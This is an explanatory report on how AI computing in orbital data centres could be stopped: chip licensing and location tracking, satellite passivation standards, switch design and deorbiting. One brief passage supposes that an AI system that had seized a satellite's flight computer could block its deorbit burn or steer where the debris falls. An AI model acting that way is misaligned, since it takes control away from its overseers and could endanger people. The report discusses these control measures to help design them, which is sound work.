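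Petrie's 2025 design answers part of the objection. It has no off message for a hacker to forge, the chip stores no secret, and outsiders could inspect the whole design. The blocks would not need to read anyone's data, although Petrie concedes that some customers may worry about what the nonces could conceal. An attacker could still turn chips off, but only by blocking their renewals for the full length of the licence or by disabling the licence service. Jamming would normally help a rogue satellite avoid shutdown, but under this design it could switch off a lawful one.

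Nvidia is right that a flaw shared by every chip could make an entire fleet fail, and that nobody could repair a flaw in the circuits in orbit. The KA-SAT attack showed how quickly one weak point can disable many machines. The danger would be greatest with a secret command that took effect at once, and smaller with a public design and licences that last a day or more, because operators would have time to notice that renewals were failing.

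The company prefers optional software that customers control. This would help an operator who has lost a satellite or wants to stop a misbehaving model, but it can't stop an operator who refuses to use it. The parking-brake comparison also fits satellites less well than cars, because every satellite operator already depends on a remote control. The dispute over orbital data centres is about whether anyone else should have one.

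### What companies and Congress have adopted

As of December 2026, the commercial system most similar to offline licensing is Intel On Demand, which O'Gara and colleagues describe. Customers bought licences to unlock features on Intel processors. The system shows that a chip can check a licence before it provides a function. It is weak evidence that the same method would withstand attacks by a determined government or company, because Intel's customers had little reason to spend millions on breaking it. According to Axios, the Center for a New American Security also thinks existing technology would need hardening against sophisticated attacks.

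Some campaigners want to go much further. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes offline licensing in a "Compute Pause Button" that would let governments halt dangerous AI training worldwide. The proposal also includes chip registries and limits on production. The paper acknowledges that some of the mechanisms that need new hardware are not ready.

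Companies and lawmakers have put more work into finding chips than into turning them off. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI computing) outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software. The software already monitors more than 100,000 chips, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). On 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026).

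The software checks a chip's location partly by measuring how long messages take, as EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains. In the general method, a server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, and the chip returns a signed answer. Since no signal travels faster than light, an answer within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away. Measurements from several servers can narrow down its position. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the accuracy is about 20 miles at best.

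Location verification adds little for orbital data centres. A satellite in low orbit travels 20 miles in about four seconds, and radar on the ground can track it without any help from its chips. Fleet Intelligence also can't stop a chip. Nvidia describes the program that customers install as read-only, and TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GPU location verification feature for AI GPUs to stop smuggling* quotes the company's statement to Reuters that neither it nor any "remote actor" can disable one of its chips.

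The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, also focuses on smuggling. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of becoming law, the bill would require exported AI chips to have some means of checking whether anyone has illegally diverted them. Periodic inspections would be enough, so the bill doesn't require any change to the chip, let alone an off switch. The government could later demand stronger mechanisms, but it would have two years to study them and another two to impose them. If Congress passed the bill in December 2026, the government might not impose them until the end of 2030.

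The bill has a good chance of becoming law. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on 3 December to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The chip industry's trade association had called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia staff had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to reporters' questions about it. Even if tracking is feasible, it is easier than building a switch that a chip's owner can't defeat.

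The committee's text would probably not cover most American orbital data centres. It applies to chips that companies export, or transfer within a foreign country, and US export rules do not count launching something into space as an export. Chips bought and launched in the United States could fall outside the law unless Congress extended it to cover launches.

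## Cutting the power for good

When a chip's licence runs out, the chip stops working, but the satellite's solar panels go on making power and its battery stays charged. At the end of a satellite's life, engineers passivate it, which means they empty or safely isolate everything on board that stores or produces energy. They do this to prevent explosions, which NASA's *Process for Limiting Orbital Debris* calls the primary contributor to hazardous debris in orbit. Old rocket stages have blown up anywhere from a few hours to 23 years after launch. The passivation rules aren't meant to stop computers, so a satellite can comply and still be able to run its chips.

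### The steps and their order

For a satellite in low orbit, a thorough passivation goes roughly like this:

1. The operator burns propellant to lower the orbit, then vents what is left, ideally through opposing thrusters so that the pushes cancel out.
2. Valves release the gas that kept the tanks under pressure.
3. The operator turns off the payload and disables the software that recovers the satellite from faults.
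4. A switch disconnects the solar panels.
5. The remaining equipment runs down the battery, and any spinning wheels lose power and slow to a stop.
6. Before the battery is empty, a final command turns off the transmitter.

The operator has to disconnect the solar panels before draining the battery, because otherwise they would recharge it. If the battery holds 3 kilowatt-hours and the basic equipment uses 300 watts, the operator then has ten hours, or about six orbits, to confirm that the earlier steps worked. After that, the satellite cannot receive commands or send telemetry, so the operator cannot correct any mistakes.

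Hull and Schonberg's *Spacecraft Passivation* describes other ways to get the order wrong. Most thruster valves close when they lose power, so an operator who cuts the power too early traps whatever is still in the tanks. Opening every valve at once pushes the satellite in all directions and may turn its antennas away from Earth. Fault-recovery software treats a loss of power as an emergency and may reconnect what the operator has just disconnected, and on some satellites nobody can disable it completely.

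The first step, using up leftover fuel, can be awkward. NASA's relay satellite TDRS-1 still had a lot of fuel after 26 years in a high orbit. Burning all of it to climb would have carried the satellite out of radio range before the fuel ran out, so its operators raised it to its disposal orbit and then put it into a flat spin, which used up the rest without disturbing the orbit.

### What the standards require

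NASA published the current edition of its standard in November 2021. ESA (2023) has its own requirements, and the guidelines from IADC (2025), a committee of thirteen space agencies, are the nearest thing to an international consensus. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sets the general duty to avoid break-ups in *Space systems — Space debris mitigation requirements* (ISO 24113) and gives more detail on how to avoid them in *Space systems — Detailed space debris mitigation requirements for spacecraft*.

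| Rules | What must happen to stored energy | Required chance that passivation works |
|---|---|---|
| NASA, 2021 | Empty every source and disconnect the panels, or keep the energy too low to break up the satellite | None given |
| IADC, 2025 | Empty every source or make it safe, and deactivate the battery's charging lines | None given |
| ISO 24113, 2023, and its companion, 2022 | Empty every source or permanently deactivate it | They limit the risk of a break-up instead |
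| ESA, 2023 | Empty every source for good and prevent refilling, or, as a second choice, show that the level is safe | 90 per cent, or 95 per cent in geostationary orbit and in low orbits that take over 25 years to decay |

Emptying an energy source is safer than isolating it, because a charged battery behind an open switch can still do harm if the switch closes. Hull and Schonberg call NASA's option of emptying the source "hard" passivation and its option of isolating the source "soft" passivation. They point out that few agreed standards define how soft passivation can be.

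Even good passivation may leave the chips with power. NASA prefers to disconnect the solar panels from the whole satellite, but where that is impossible it accepts disconnecting the battery from its charger, which is all the IADC guideline on batteries recommends. On most satellites in low orbit, disconnecting the charger would still cut power to the chips each time the satellite entered the Earth's shadow. But in the dawn-to-dusk orbit that suits orbital data centres, the panels could power the chips directly almost all the time.

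The agencies also disagree about how strongly to favor permanent shutdown. ESA puts irreversible methods first. NASA says its rules are not meant to require irreversible methods that could cause unreasonable errors or malfunctions. Both positions make sense, because ESA's protects everyone else in orbit over the following decades and NASA's reduces the risk that a shutdown mechanism will disable a working mission.

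Many satellites are only partly passivated. Hull and Schonberg looked at 32 missions run by NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, of which 14 needed to passivate their pressure systems. They write that only three planned something close to hard passivation, although they label six that way in their tables. Among the missions that would leave gas in single-propellant tanks, the remaining pressure averaged about 15 per cent of the tank's burst pressure. Earlier impact tests suggest that a tank at that pressure would leak rather than shatter if debris hit it, which makes the shortfall less alarming.

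*Status of ESA Missions Compliance and Evolution of Requirements* (Letizia, de Courson and colleagues, 2026) reports that compliance with the passivation requirements tends to worsen as ESA's own projects move through their reviews. ESA is nonetheless studying higher targets and plans to introduce new requirements in 2030.

If ESA's rules applied to Starmind, SpaceX's example layout, at just over 700 kilometres, might well fall under the 95 per cent rule. NASA says objects above 700 kilometres can stay in orbit for hundreds of years. Large, light panels would bring a satellite down sooner. In a fleet of 100,000, a 95 per cent success rate would still leave 5,000 satellites with energy on board.

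None of these documents automatically binds SpaceX, which answers to the FCC. The FCC's *Mitigation of Orbital Debris in the New Space Age* (2020) explains that the agency has since 2004 required applicants to disclose their debris plans. The FCC also has a rule on venting fuel, but operators can ask for a waiver.

### Batteries that exploded

DMSP-F13, an American military weather satellite launched in 1995, broke up on 3 February 2015. NASA's *Orbital Debris Quarterly News* (2015) plotted 67 pieces as of 12 March. According to the space journalist Leonard David, the official review attributed the break-up to the battery charger, where a bundle of wires had failed after years of being squeezed. The review also concluded that nobody could have prevented the break-up.

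Clark (2015), in *DMSP satellite's break-up linked to battery failure*, wrote that investigators had identified six more satellites in orbit at risk from the same fault. Phillips, in *Satellite breakups and related events*, notes that the whole series shared the suspect charger, which engineers redesigned for the next series. Another satellite in the series, DMSP-F12, broke up in October 2016, long after its operators had retired it. Phillips also records that operators passivated F13 after it broke up, so the satellite could apparently still receive commands.

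NOAA-16, a civilian weather satellite of similar construction, better shows the risk of switching a satellite off and leaving it. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) announced in June 2014 that it had turned the satellite off. The satellite broke up in November 2015, and NASA's *Orbital Debris Quarterly News* (2016) counted 136 tracked objects, including the main body. NASA plotted each piece's highest and lowest altitudes against the time it took to circle the Earth. The points formed an X, which is typical of an explosion in a circular orbit because the blast throws some pieces into longer orbits and others into shorter ones.

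The plot doesn't show what exploded. A battery is the obvious suspect, given the history of related satellites, but this is unproven. Spaceflight101's *NOAA Weather Satellite suffers in-orbit Breakup* describes an earlier case, NOAA-8, which shed six pieces in December 1985 after a suspected battery overcharge.

### The race to retire Spaceway-1

In December 2019 an unexplained fault badly damaged the batteries of Spaceway-1, a geostationary television satellite that Boeing had built for DirecTV. Boeing concluded that the cells might burst if they were recharged, and SpaceNews reported that DirecTV had no way to isolate the damaged ones. DirecTV turned off the payload and ran the satellite directly from its solar panels, which was safe only while they stayed in sunlight. On 25 February 2020 the satellite would begin passing through the Earth's shadow, where it would have to use the batteries.

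On 19 January, the FCC permitted an emergency disposal (FCC, 2020). Light Reading reported that AT&T, DirecTV's parent company, expected the manoeuvres to take about 21 days and leave at least seven for venting fuel. AT&T warned that it would not have time to vent all of the roughly 73 kilograms of propellant on board. By 10 February, Spaceway-1 had finished its climb, 500 kilometres above the geostationary ring and 200 kilometres higher than planned. SpaceNews suggested that the extra climb may have been a way to use up more fuel. Telescopes then showed that the satellite was no longer holding its orientation, as expected after a shutdown.

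The rescue succeeded because everything on the satellite except the battery still worked. When DIRECTV (2017) applied to keep the satellite in service for longer, it assured the FCC that no single failure could prevent the satellite's disposal. That assurance held up, but it covered moving the satellite, and the emergency came from a battery that nobody could disconnect. According to Los Angeles Times' *DirecTV says battery cells on one of its satellites may blow up* (2020), the satellite had outlived its contract, and Boeing blamed the emergency on an unlikely series of events.

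DirecTV had about five weeks between asking for permission and the first eclipse, and only one satellite to move. If a battery fault affected satellites across a large constellation in low orbit, the operator might have far less time. A satellite that crosses the Earth's shadow on every orbit would need its battery again within about an hour. The dawn-to-dusk orbit would help because it has long seasons without eclipses.

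### Why the panels are hard to disconnect

Satellite designers try to make sure that the power never goes off. Many power systems have no switch that can cut off all the solar panels, because one that opened by accident would end the mission. Hull and Schonberg found that many operators are reluctant to add such a switch for this reason. They also note that the people who have to shut a satellite down are often those who spent years keeping it running.

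The simplest design puts a switch in the line between the panels and everything else. All the satellite's power then has to pass through the switch, which wastes some of it as heat. The loss is

P = I²R,

where I is the current and R the resistance of the switch. At the 1,000 amps that a 100-kilowatt satellite might need, a switch with a resistance of one thousandth of an ohm would lose 1,000 watts. If the designer splits the panels into 100 sections of 10 amps, each with its own switch, each switch loses a tenth of a watt and all of them together lose only 10.

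Splitting the panels also protects against false triggering, because one switch that opened by mistake would cut off only 1 per cent of the power. But full disconnection requires all 100 switches to open. If each has a one in 1,000 chance of sticking, the chance that they all open is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90 per cent, which would miss ESA's stricter target even if nothing else failed. Putting two switches in series on each section would raise the chance of full disconnection to 99.99 per cent, unless a bad batch of relays made both switches in a pair stick.

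Another option is to short-circuit the panels. A solar panel produces nearly the same current over a wide range of voltages, and power is voltage multiplied by current, so a panel held near zero volts delivers almost no power. Many satellites already shed surplus power this way. The switch is connected across the panels instead of in the main power line, so it wastes little power while open. However, if the switch is a transistor that needs power to stay closed, it will open when the satellite loses power, and the panels will start supplying power again. A latching relay would avoid this because it stays closed without power.

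Both kinds of switch can be reversed. To make the cut permanent, a designer could use a fuse that burns out on command or a small explosive charge that severs the cable. NASA advises against firing explosive devices during passivation unless they help to empty a pressurised system. Debris may have damaged a device without anyone detecting it, and the device could then shed fragments when fired. A fuse looks safer, but it has to carry the full current for years without blowing early.

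A permanent switch needs stronger protection than the usual pair of commands to arm and execute. A designer could require the two commands to arrive on separate passes, each with a different key, and add a one-day delay during which the satellite reports that it is armed and the operator can cancel. The delay would make the switch useless in an emergency, but an operator who had already stopped the chips with an ordinary relay could wait.

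### Satellites that came back to life

AMSAT-OSCAR 7, a satellite that radio amateurs launched in November 1974, stopped working in 1981 when its battery short-circuited. In June 2002 an amateur heard it transmitting again. The accepted explanation is that the short had kept the voltage too low for anything on board to run, until the shorted battery broke the circuit and the solar panels could power the radio directly. Without a working battery, the satellite shut down whenever it entered the Earth's shadow and restarted when it came out. Amateurs kept using it for more than twenty years.

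LES-1, an experimental military satellite built by MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, went silent in 1967, two years after its launch. Phil Williams, an amateur radio astronomer in Cornwall, picked up its signal around the beginning of 2013. The usual explanation is that the decaying battery short-circuited in a way that let current from the solar panels reach the transmitter, but nobody can inspect the satellite to check. The signal rose and faded every few seconds as the satellite tumbled and its panels turned in and out of the sunlight.

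In both cases the battery failed but the panels stayed connected, and the wiring later changed by itself. An AI satellite left in that state could have a lot of power to restart with. A flat panel with cells on one face, tumbling at random, collects on average a quarter of what it would collect facing the Sun. Panels rated at 100 kilowatts would still average 25 kilowatts in sunlight, compared with about one kilowatt on Google's Suncatcher prototype.

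A working AI service is much less likely than a working radio. The power would come in bursts, and a computer that takes several minutes to start might never finish before the panels turned away from the Sun. Its cooling might also have failed. The risk of the AI service restarting is greater on a satellite that still holds its orientation or can regain it. Galaxy 15 regained its orientation in 2010, when a flat battery reset its electronics and Intelsat regained control. A restart can therefore also help the operator, and a permanent power cut would have prevented this recovery.

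### Keeping AI chips off

An operator who wants the chips to stay off has four main choices.

| Method | If power returns by accident | Can the operator undo it? | What a false trigger costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible switch on the chips' supply | The chips stay off if the switch holds its position | Yes, by command | Some computing time |
| Chips that need permission at every start | The chips draw power but do no useful work | Yes, with a new licence | Computing time until the licence arrives |
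| Permanent cut to the chips only | The chips get no power | No | All the satellite's paid work, but not control of it |
| Permanent cut to the whole satellite | Nothing runs | No | The satellite, and any chance to steer it |

A reversible switch is the best choice for an emergency because operators can use it early, on weak evidence, and restore power if they were wrong. But anyone who can send the "on" command can restart the chips, and so can a fault that closes the switch. The switch also needs to keep its position through a power loss, and no automatic recovery routine should be able to close it.

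Chips with Petrie's security blocks need permission to start, so they would stay idle even if the relay closed again and the satellite revived after thirty years. This protection depends on the licence keys staying secret for as long as the satellite is in orbit. A cheaper version would work with existing chips. The operator could store the AI model in encrypted form and send the decryption key by radio at each start, to be kept only in memory that goes blank without power. A revived computer could not run the model unless software on board had saved a copy of the key.

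Permanently cutting power to the chips alone deserves more attention than the standards give it. This would make the computers useless but leave the bus able to take commands, as ECSS requires, and lower the satellite's orbit for re-entry. Cutting power to the whole satellite should come last, after its final manoeuvre. An operator who did this at 700 kilometres to stop a dangerous AI system would stop it but leave a derelict satellite that might stay in orbit for decades.

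Each satellite's permanent switch should also have its own key. A fleet-wide key suits a reversible switch, because the operator can correct a mistake. If the same key could blow fuses, one wrong command could destroy the whole fleet's computers in an afternoon. Using separate keys would take longer, but by then the reversible switches should already have stopped the chips.

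## Bringing a satellite down

A satellite without power can't move out of the way of other satellites, and it might turn back on if its energy sources are still connected. Both problems end when it re-enters the atmosphere. An operator can use the satellite's engines to lower it, or let the thin upper air slow it until it falls. Another spacecraft could in principle capture it and pull it down, but so far that is rare and expensive.

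### One burn or a long spiral

A satellite stays up because it moves sideways so fast that it keeps falling past the Earth. If it slows slightly, the opposite side of its orbit drops. An engine burn that lowers this point to about 60 kilometres, where the air is thick enough to break up a satellite, ends the mission in half an orbit. The change in speed needed is

Δv = √(μ/r₁) × [1 − √(2r₂/(r₁ + r₂))],

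where r₁ is the starting distance from the centre of the Earth, r₂ is the distance at the new low point and μ is the Earth's gravity constant, as before. From 700 kilometres, r₁ is 7,078 kilometres and r₂ is 6,438. The satellite travels at 7,504 metres per second and has to lose about 180 of them, or 2.4 per cent. It re-enters roughly 45 minutes later. Because the operator chooses when to fire the engine, the operator also chooses where the debris falls, usually a remote part of the ocean. Engineers call this a controlled re-entry.

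A 100-kilowatt satellite weighs four tonnes at the 40 kilograms per kilowatt that Turyshev assumes. Slowing it by 180 metres per second in ten minutes takes 1,200 newtons of thrust, more than the main engine of a typical large communications satellite provides. The burn would also use about 315 kilograms of a common chemical propellant that leaves the nozzle at 2,200 metres per second.

Electric thrusters, which Starlink satellites use, need much less propellant. They expel charged gas at perhaps 15,000 metres per second, but they push so weakly that the satellite sinks in a long spiral. Descending from 700 kilometres to 300 takes a speed change of about 220 metres per second and only 60 kilograms of gas. With half a newton of thrust, about the weight of a small egg, the descent lasts around 20 days. With a tenth of a newton, it lasts more than three months. Air drag then brings the satellite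 down, usually within a few weeks, but the operator has little control over where any surviving pieces land.

Starlink's climb times are a rough check on these figures. SpaceX told the FCC that its satellites take about 15 to 17 days to climb from where the rocket releases them to their working orbits.

### Computing on the way down

Half a newton of electric thrust uses about 6 kilowatts. A 100-kilowatt satellite would have about 94 kilowatts left, enough to run its chips at nearly full power for most of the descent. Ordering an AI satellite out of orbit is therefore not a reliable way to stop its computing. The usual passivation sequence adds to the problem by turning off the payload only after the burns. An operator who wants to stop the computing should cut power to the chips before starting the burns.

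A descent also needs far more working equipment than a shutdown. The satellite needs a receiver, a decoder and a switch that works once to stop the chips. To descend using electric thrusters, it has to determine its position, point in the right direction and keep the thrusters running for weeks, while its operator steers it past objects in lower orbits.

A single chemical burn could bring down a satellite and destroy it, chips included, in under an hour, which might appeal to a government facing a dangerous AI system. But the burn can't be undone, and the operator might have to wait for the satellite to reach a position from which the debris would fall into the sea. The burn also depends on the flight computer, so an AI system that had taken control of that computer could block the burn or, worse, use it to choose where the debris falls.

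### How long the air takes

There is still a little air at 1,000 kilometres, and a satellite that runs into it loses energy and sinks. For a circular orbit, the rate is

da/dt = −ρ × (C × A/m) × √(μa),

where a is the distance from the centre of the Earth, ρ is the density of the air, A is the area that the satellite presents to it, m is its mass and C, usually about 2.2, depends on its shape. A satellite with 0.01 square metres of area per kilogram, a common value, loses around 50 metres a day at 500 kilometres, less than 3 metres at 700 and about 30 centimetres at 1,000.

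A satellite comes down much faster when the Sun is active, because the Sun heats the upper atmosphere and makes it swell. At 500 kilometres, the air can be twenty times as dense at the peak of the Sun's 11-year cycle as at its lowest point. The table gives rough decay times for the same satellite, calculated from typical air densities in engineering tables.

| Starting altitude | If solar activity stayed high | If it stayed average | If it stayed low |
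|---|---|---|---|
| 400 km | 11 weeks | 6 months | 1.6 years |
| 500 km | 1 year | 3 years | 15 years |
| 600 km | 4 years | 17 years | 100 years |
| 700 km | 15 years | 80 years | 400 years |
| 800 km | 50 years | 260 years | 1,100 years |
| 1,000 km | 350 years | 1,400 years | 4,000 years |

The Sun's activity rises and falls over a cycle of about 11 years, so the middle column is the best guide for any time much longer than that. Shorter times depend on when in the cycle the satellite fails. In its annual report on the space environment, ESA (2026) allows for this by starting the calculation in each year of the cycle and, for circular orbits, taking the middle result.

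Below about 500 kilometres, drag is a good backup because it needs no command or power and works even if the owner refuses to bring the satellite down. To stay up, the owner would have to keep firing the thrusters, and the propellant would eventually run out. No software can disable drag, but it takes months or years to bring a satellite down, and the chips could run for most of that time. At 1,000 kilometres, drag is too slow to be a backup on any timescale that matters to people.

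Satellites built for AI would fall faster than the one in the table. Solar panels that turn 30 per cent of sunlight into electricity need about 250 square metres to produce 100 kilowatts. If the panels tumbled at random, half of that area would face the air on average, or 0.03 square metres per kilogram for a four-tonne satellite. That cuts the times in the table to about a third, so a dead satellite at 700 kilometres would take about 25 years to fall instead of 80. Radiators would shorten this further.

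In a dawn-to-dusk orbit, a satellite that has lost contact but still keeps its panels facing the Sun sinks much more slowly than one that is tumbling, because the panels fly almost edge-on through the air. Drag therefore takes longest to bring down the satellites most likely to keep computing.

### The limits and the targets

Under the IADC's 2002 guidelines, a satellite should leave low orbit as soon as practicable after its mission, and within 25 years at most. This has been the international norm for most of the time since. In 2022 the FCC adopted a five-year limit for satellites that end their missions in low orbit, which applies to those launched since late September 2024. ESA adopted its own five-year limit in 2023. It also requires that the total chance of hitting anything larger than a centimetre between the end of the mission and re-entry stay below one in 1,000. ESA's rules apply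 only to its own projects.

In average conditions, a dead AI satellite with the large panels described above will come down within the five-year limit if it orbits below about 600 kilometres. Higher up, the operator can comply only if the satellite still works when it is time to leave orbit.

A second set of rules covers how often disposal has to succeed. NASA asks for a probability of success of at least 90 per cent. The US government's standard practices, revised in 2019, add a goal of at least 99 per cent for constellations of 100 satellites or more. The FCC asks applicants to disclose the reliability they expect, and operators have contested how much they should have to reveal. New Space Economy's *Order on Reconsideration Related to the FCC's 2020 Orbital Debris Mitigation Order* lists Boeing, EchoStar, Hughes, Planet, Spire and Telesat among those that asked the agency to reconsider,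 partly over disposal reliability in large systems.

ESA considers 90 per cent too low. It says this rate would not by itself reduce the amount of debris, and that operators will soon need to approach 100 per cent.

### What happened to satellites that finished their missions

To judge whether disposal worked, ESA looks for satellites that have stopped manoeuvring and calculates how long each will stay in orbit, rather than asking operators. A satellite normally counts as finished only after a full calendar year without a manoeuvre, so the latest results run to 2024. The results don't cover passivation, which ground tracking can't reliably detect.

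The table shows what became of satellites whose missions in low orbit have ended since 2020, judged against the 25-year limit.

| Mass | Already low enough to come down in time | Lowered from a higher orbit, or steered to a controlled re-entry | Will stay up too long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 kg | 99.1% | 0% | 0.9% |
| 10 to 100 kg | 87.3% | 0.4% | 12.3% |
| 100 to 1,000 kg | 91.0% | 1.0% | 8.1% |
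| Over 1,000 kg | 41% | 15% | 43% |

The good results for small and medium satellites are almost entirely due to the orbits they used. Constellations make up most of the class between 100 and 1,000 kilograms, and they mostly use low orbits, where air drag would have brought their satellites down within 25 years even if the operator did nothing. Many operators lowered their satellites anyway, which shortened their time in orbit further.

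The record is poor for satellites that needed to be moved. Of those over a tonne, 58 per cent either started too high or ended in a controlled re-entry. Only 15 per cent of all satellites over a tonne got down, or about one in four of those that needed to be moved. For most of the rest, operators made no visible attempt. Some of these satellites had presumably stopped working, and others belonged to operators who never planned to lower them.

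A 100-kilowatt AI satellite would belong in this heaviest class, but the comparison is a little unfair because many of the large satellites retired since 2020 date from a time when few operators took the 25-year limit seriously. Compliance has risen over the past decade, though unevenly. Among satellites of all sizes that needed to move, between 5 and 85 per cent met the 25-year limit, depending on the year. No more than 65 per cent met the five-year limit in any year.

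Iridium's first constellation is closer to what an orbital data centre might look like after many years in service. The company launched 95 satellites between 1997 and 2002 to provide telephone service from an altitude of about 780 kilometres. As replacements arrived from 2017, Iridium lowered most of the old satellites that still worked. About 30 had already failed in orbit, and air drag will take many decades to bring them down.

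Iridium 33, a working satellite, collided with a dead Russian satellite in February 2009. Both broke into large clouds of debris, and ESA still includes their fragments in its count of close approaches for 2025.

Iridium kept its satellites in service well beyond their planned lives, which gave more of them time to fail. AI operators may have less reason to keep theirs running that long. If chips keep failing with nobody to replace them, and newer ones do the same work with less electricity, retiring a satellite early may be cheaper. Early retirement would make disposal easier, because an operator can lower only a satellite that still responds.

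### Starlink's one inactive satellite

In March 2026, when SpaceX was operating over 10,000 satellites, it told the FCC that it had "only one inactive satellite in orbit" after more than 20,000 satellite-years of experience. That is impressively few, and the Secure World Foundation, which criticised the Starmind application, also praised Starlink's disposal record. But the count covers only satellites in orbit on one day, so it leaves out every satellite that failed and had already burned up.

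In December 2025, a Starlink satellite at 418 kilometres lost contact, vented its propellant and began to tumble. SpaceX expected it to re-enter within weeks. In February 2022, a magnetic storm thickened the air around 49 newly launched satellites, and up to 40 of them fell back to Earth. Satellites that re-enter this quickly would not appear in a count of inactive satellites taken a few months later.

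A simple relation shows how much the altitude matters. If failures happen at a steady rate, the number of derelicts eventually settles at

N = f × D,

where f is the number of failures a year and D is the average number of years that a dead satellite takes to come down. Suppose that ten satellites a year fail, all of them so low that they re-enter in about five weeks. At any moment, there will be one derelict in orbit. Move the same ten failures to 700 kilometres, where a dead AI satellite takes about 25 years to fall, and the number climbs to 250. Near 1,000 kilometres it would keep climbing for centuries.

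So the count of one is good evidence that Starlink's methods keep its own orbits clear, but we can't tell from it how often the satellites fail. SpaceX also said its rate of successful disposals was far better than NASA and FCC guidelines require, but didn't give the rate in that filing. It didn't define "inactive" either, so the count might leave out a satellite that had lost its payload but could still steer, or one that had stopped responding to some commands.

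The satellites are also young. The 20,000 satellite-years average out to about two years for each of the 10,000 satellites, and SpaceX designs them to last around five. The record therefore includes less experience with old satellites than with new ones, and failures from worn-out parts would appear mainly in the old ones.

### What the FCC accepted for Starmind

The FCC's approval of Starmind covers six altitude bands. GeekRadar reports that the agency accepted SpaceX's debris plan for the two bands below 600 kilometres. The other four start at 686 kilometres or higher, and SpaceX must submit a final debris plan with an application to modify its licence before it puts satellites there. It must also report twice a year on how many satellites are in orbit, how many have re-entered and how often it acted to avoid a close approach.

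The line at 600 kilometres is sensible, because it roughly matches the altitude below which a dead satellite would meet the five-year limit unaided. But it doesn't settle the hardest question for almost the whole constellation. Canales (2026), in *Starmind*, points out that nearly all the satellites in SpaceX's layout lie above the line. Canales used to work at Viasat, which opposed the application, but SpaceX's numbers support the point. Its example layout has 998,240 satellites, all above 686 kilometres and about half between 946 and 1,002.

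SpaceX describes the layout as representative and could change it. The lower bands would be enough for the single satellite due by 2033. To fit the 100,000 due by 2035, the company will have to crowd them below 600 kilometres or persuade the FCC that it can reliably bring satellites down from higher orbits.

SpaceX had also asked to leave some high satellites in long-lived disposal orbits around the Earth or send them into orbit around the Sun. The FCC deferred that request and will require a justification before SpaceX deploys any satellite meant for such disposal.

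The attraction of this is probably that it would spare the atmosphere. If a million satellites lasted five years each, about 550 would have to re-enter every day. ESA counted 1,200 intact objects re-entering in all of 2025. Scientists worry about what so much burning metal would do to the upper atmosphere. SpaceX has promised to study this with government agencies and to expand the constellation in phases.

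Sending a satellite into orbit around the Sun would take much more propellant and time than lowering it, though. An electric spiral from 1,000 kilometres down to 300 kilometres takes a speed change of about 376 metres per second. A spiral outwards from 1,000 kilometres until the satellite escapes the Earth takes about 7,350, nearly twenty times as much. For a four-tonne satellite with the thruster described earlier, escaping would take roughly 1,550 kilograms of propellant instead of 100, and a year and a half of thrust instead of five weeks. A satellite that failed on the way would be stranded in a higher orbit than the one it started in.

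Neither an orbit around the Sun nor a long-lived disposal orbit suits a computer that someone needs to be sure of stopping. A satellite orbiting the Sun has almost unbroken sunlight and no air to bring it down, and it drifts farther from any transmitter on Earth. If its panels stayed connected, it could keep computing where hardly anyone could command it. A satellite in a long-lived disposal orbit could also keep computing, though it would stay within radio range. The FCC could reasonably require a permanent cut to the chips' power before approving either orbit. This is much less necessary for a satellite that will soon re-enter the atmosphere.

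### Ten thousand derelicts

The best-known objection to Starmind is the number of satellites that could fail to come down as planned. Secure World Foundation's *Comments on SpaceX's Orbital Data Center Application* (2026) calculated that if 99 per cent of a million satellites came down as planned, up to 10,000 would not. At the time, slightly fewer than 15,000 working satellites were in low orbit. The foundation argued that existing limits apply to individual satellites and were never meant for fleets of this size. A common limit for a single satellite is a one in 10,000 risk that falling debris injures or kills someone. If a million satellites each only just met that limit, they would cause about 100 casualties on average.

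The estimate could easily be higher. If disposal succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the rate NASA asks for, 100,000 satellites would be enough to leave 10,000 derelicts. Operators also have to replace satellites that wear out. If each satellite lasts five years, keeping a million in orbit for 15 years would mean launching about three million satellites. Even at a 99 per cent success rate, disposal would fail for 30,000 of them.

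SpaceX replied, mainly to its competitors Amazon and Viasat, that its critics had assumed failure rates and orbits that matched neither its filing nor its experience. To keep failures out of high orbits, the company said it would release each satellite at a low altitude and check it there before raising it, so that one with a serious defect would fall back quickly. For Starlink, the check takes one to three days. Each satellite would carry enough propellant to climb, hold its place and come down again. SpaceX also said it was working on designs to reduce the danger from satellites that fail and come down on their own.

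Testing satellites at low altitude is a good idea, and the Starlink record suggests that it works for defects present at launch. It does little about parts that wear out in the fourth year, or about a faulty software update sent to satellites already at 1,000 kilometres. The Center for Space Environmentalism (2026) complained that SpaceX's reply had failed to address environmental and sustainability concerns. The complaint is partly fair on disposal, because SpaceX put off its detailed collision estimates until it had settled the design and chosen the altitudes.

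SpaceX also argued that the constellation would occupy only 0.005 per cent of the space between 500 and 2,000 kilometres. It calculated this by drawing an imaginary tube one kilometre wide around each orbit and adding up the volumes. The sum is right, but it applies only to satellites that stay in their tubes. A derelict leaves its tube and descends through every lower altitude, including those used by Starlink and crewed space stations.

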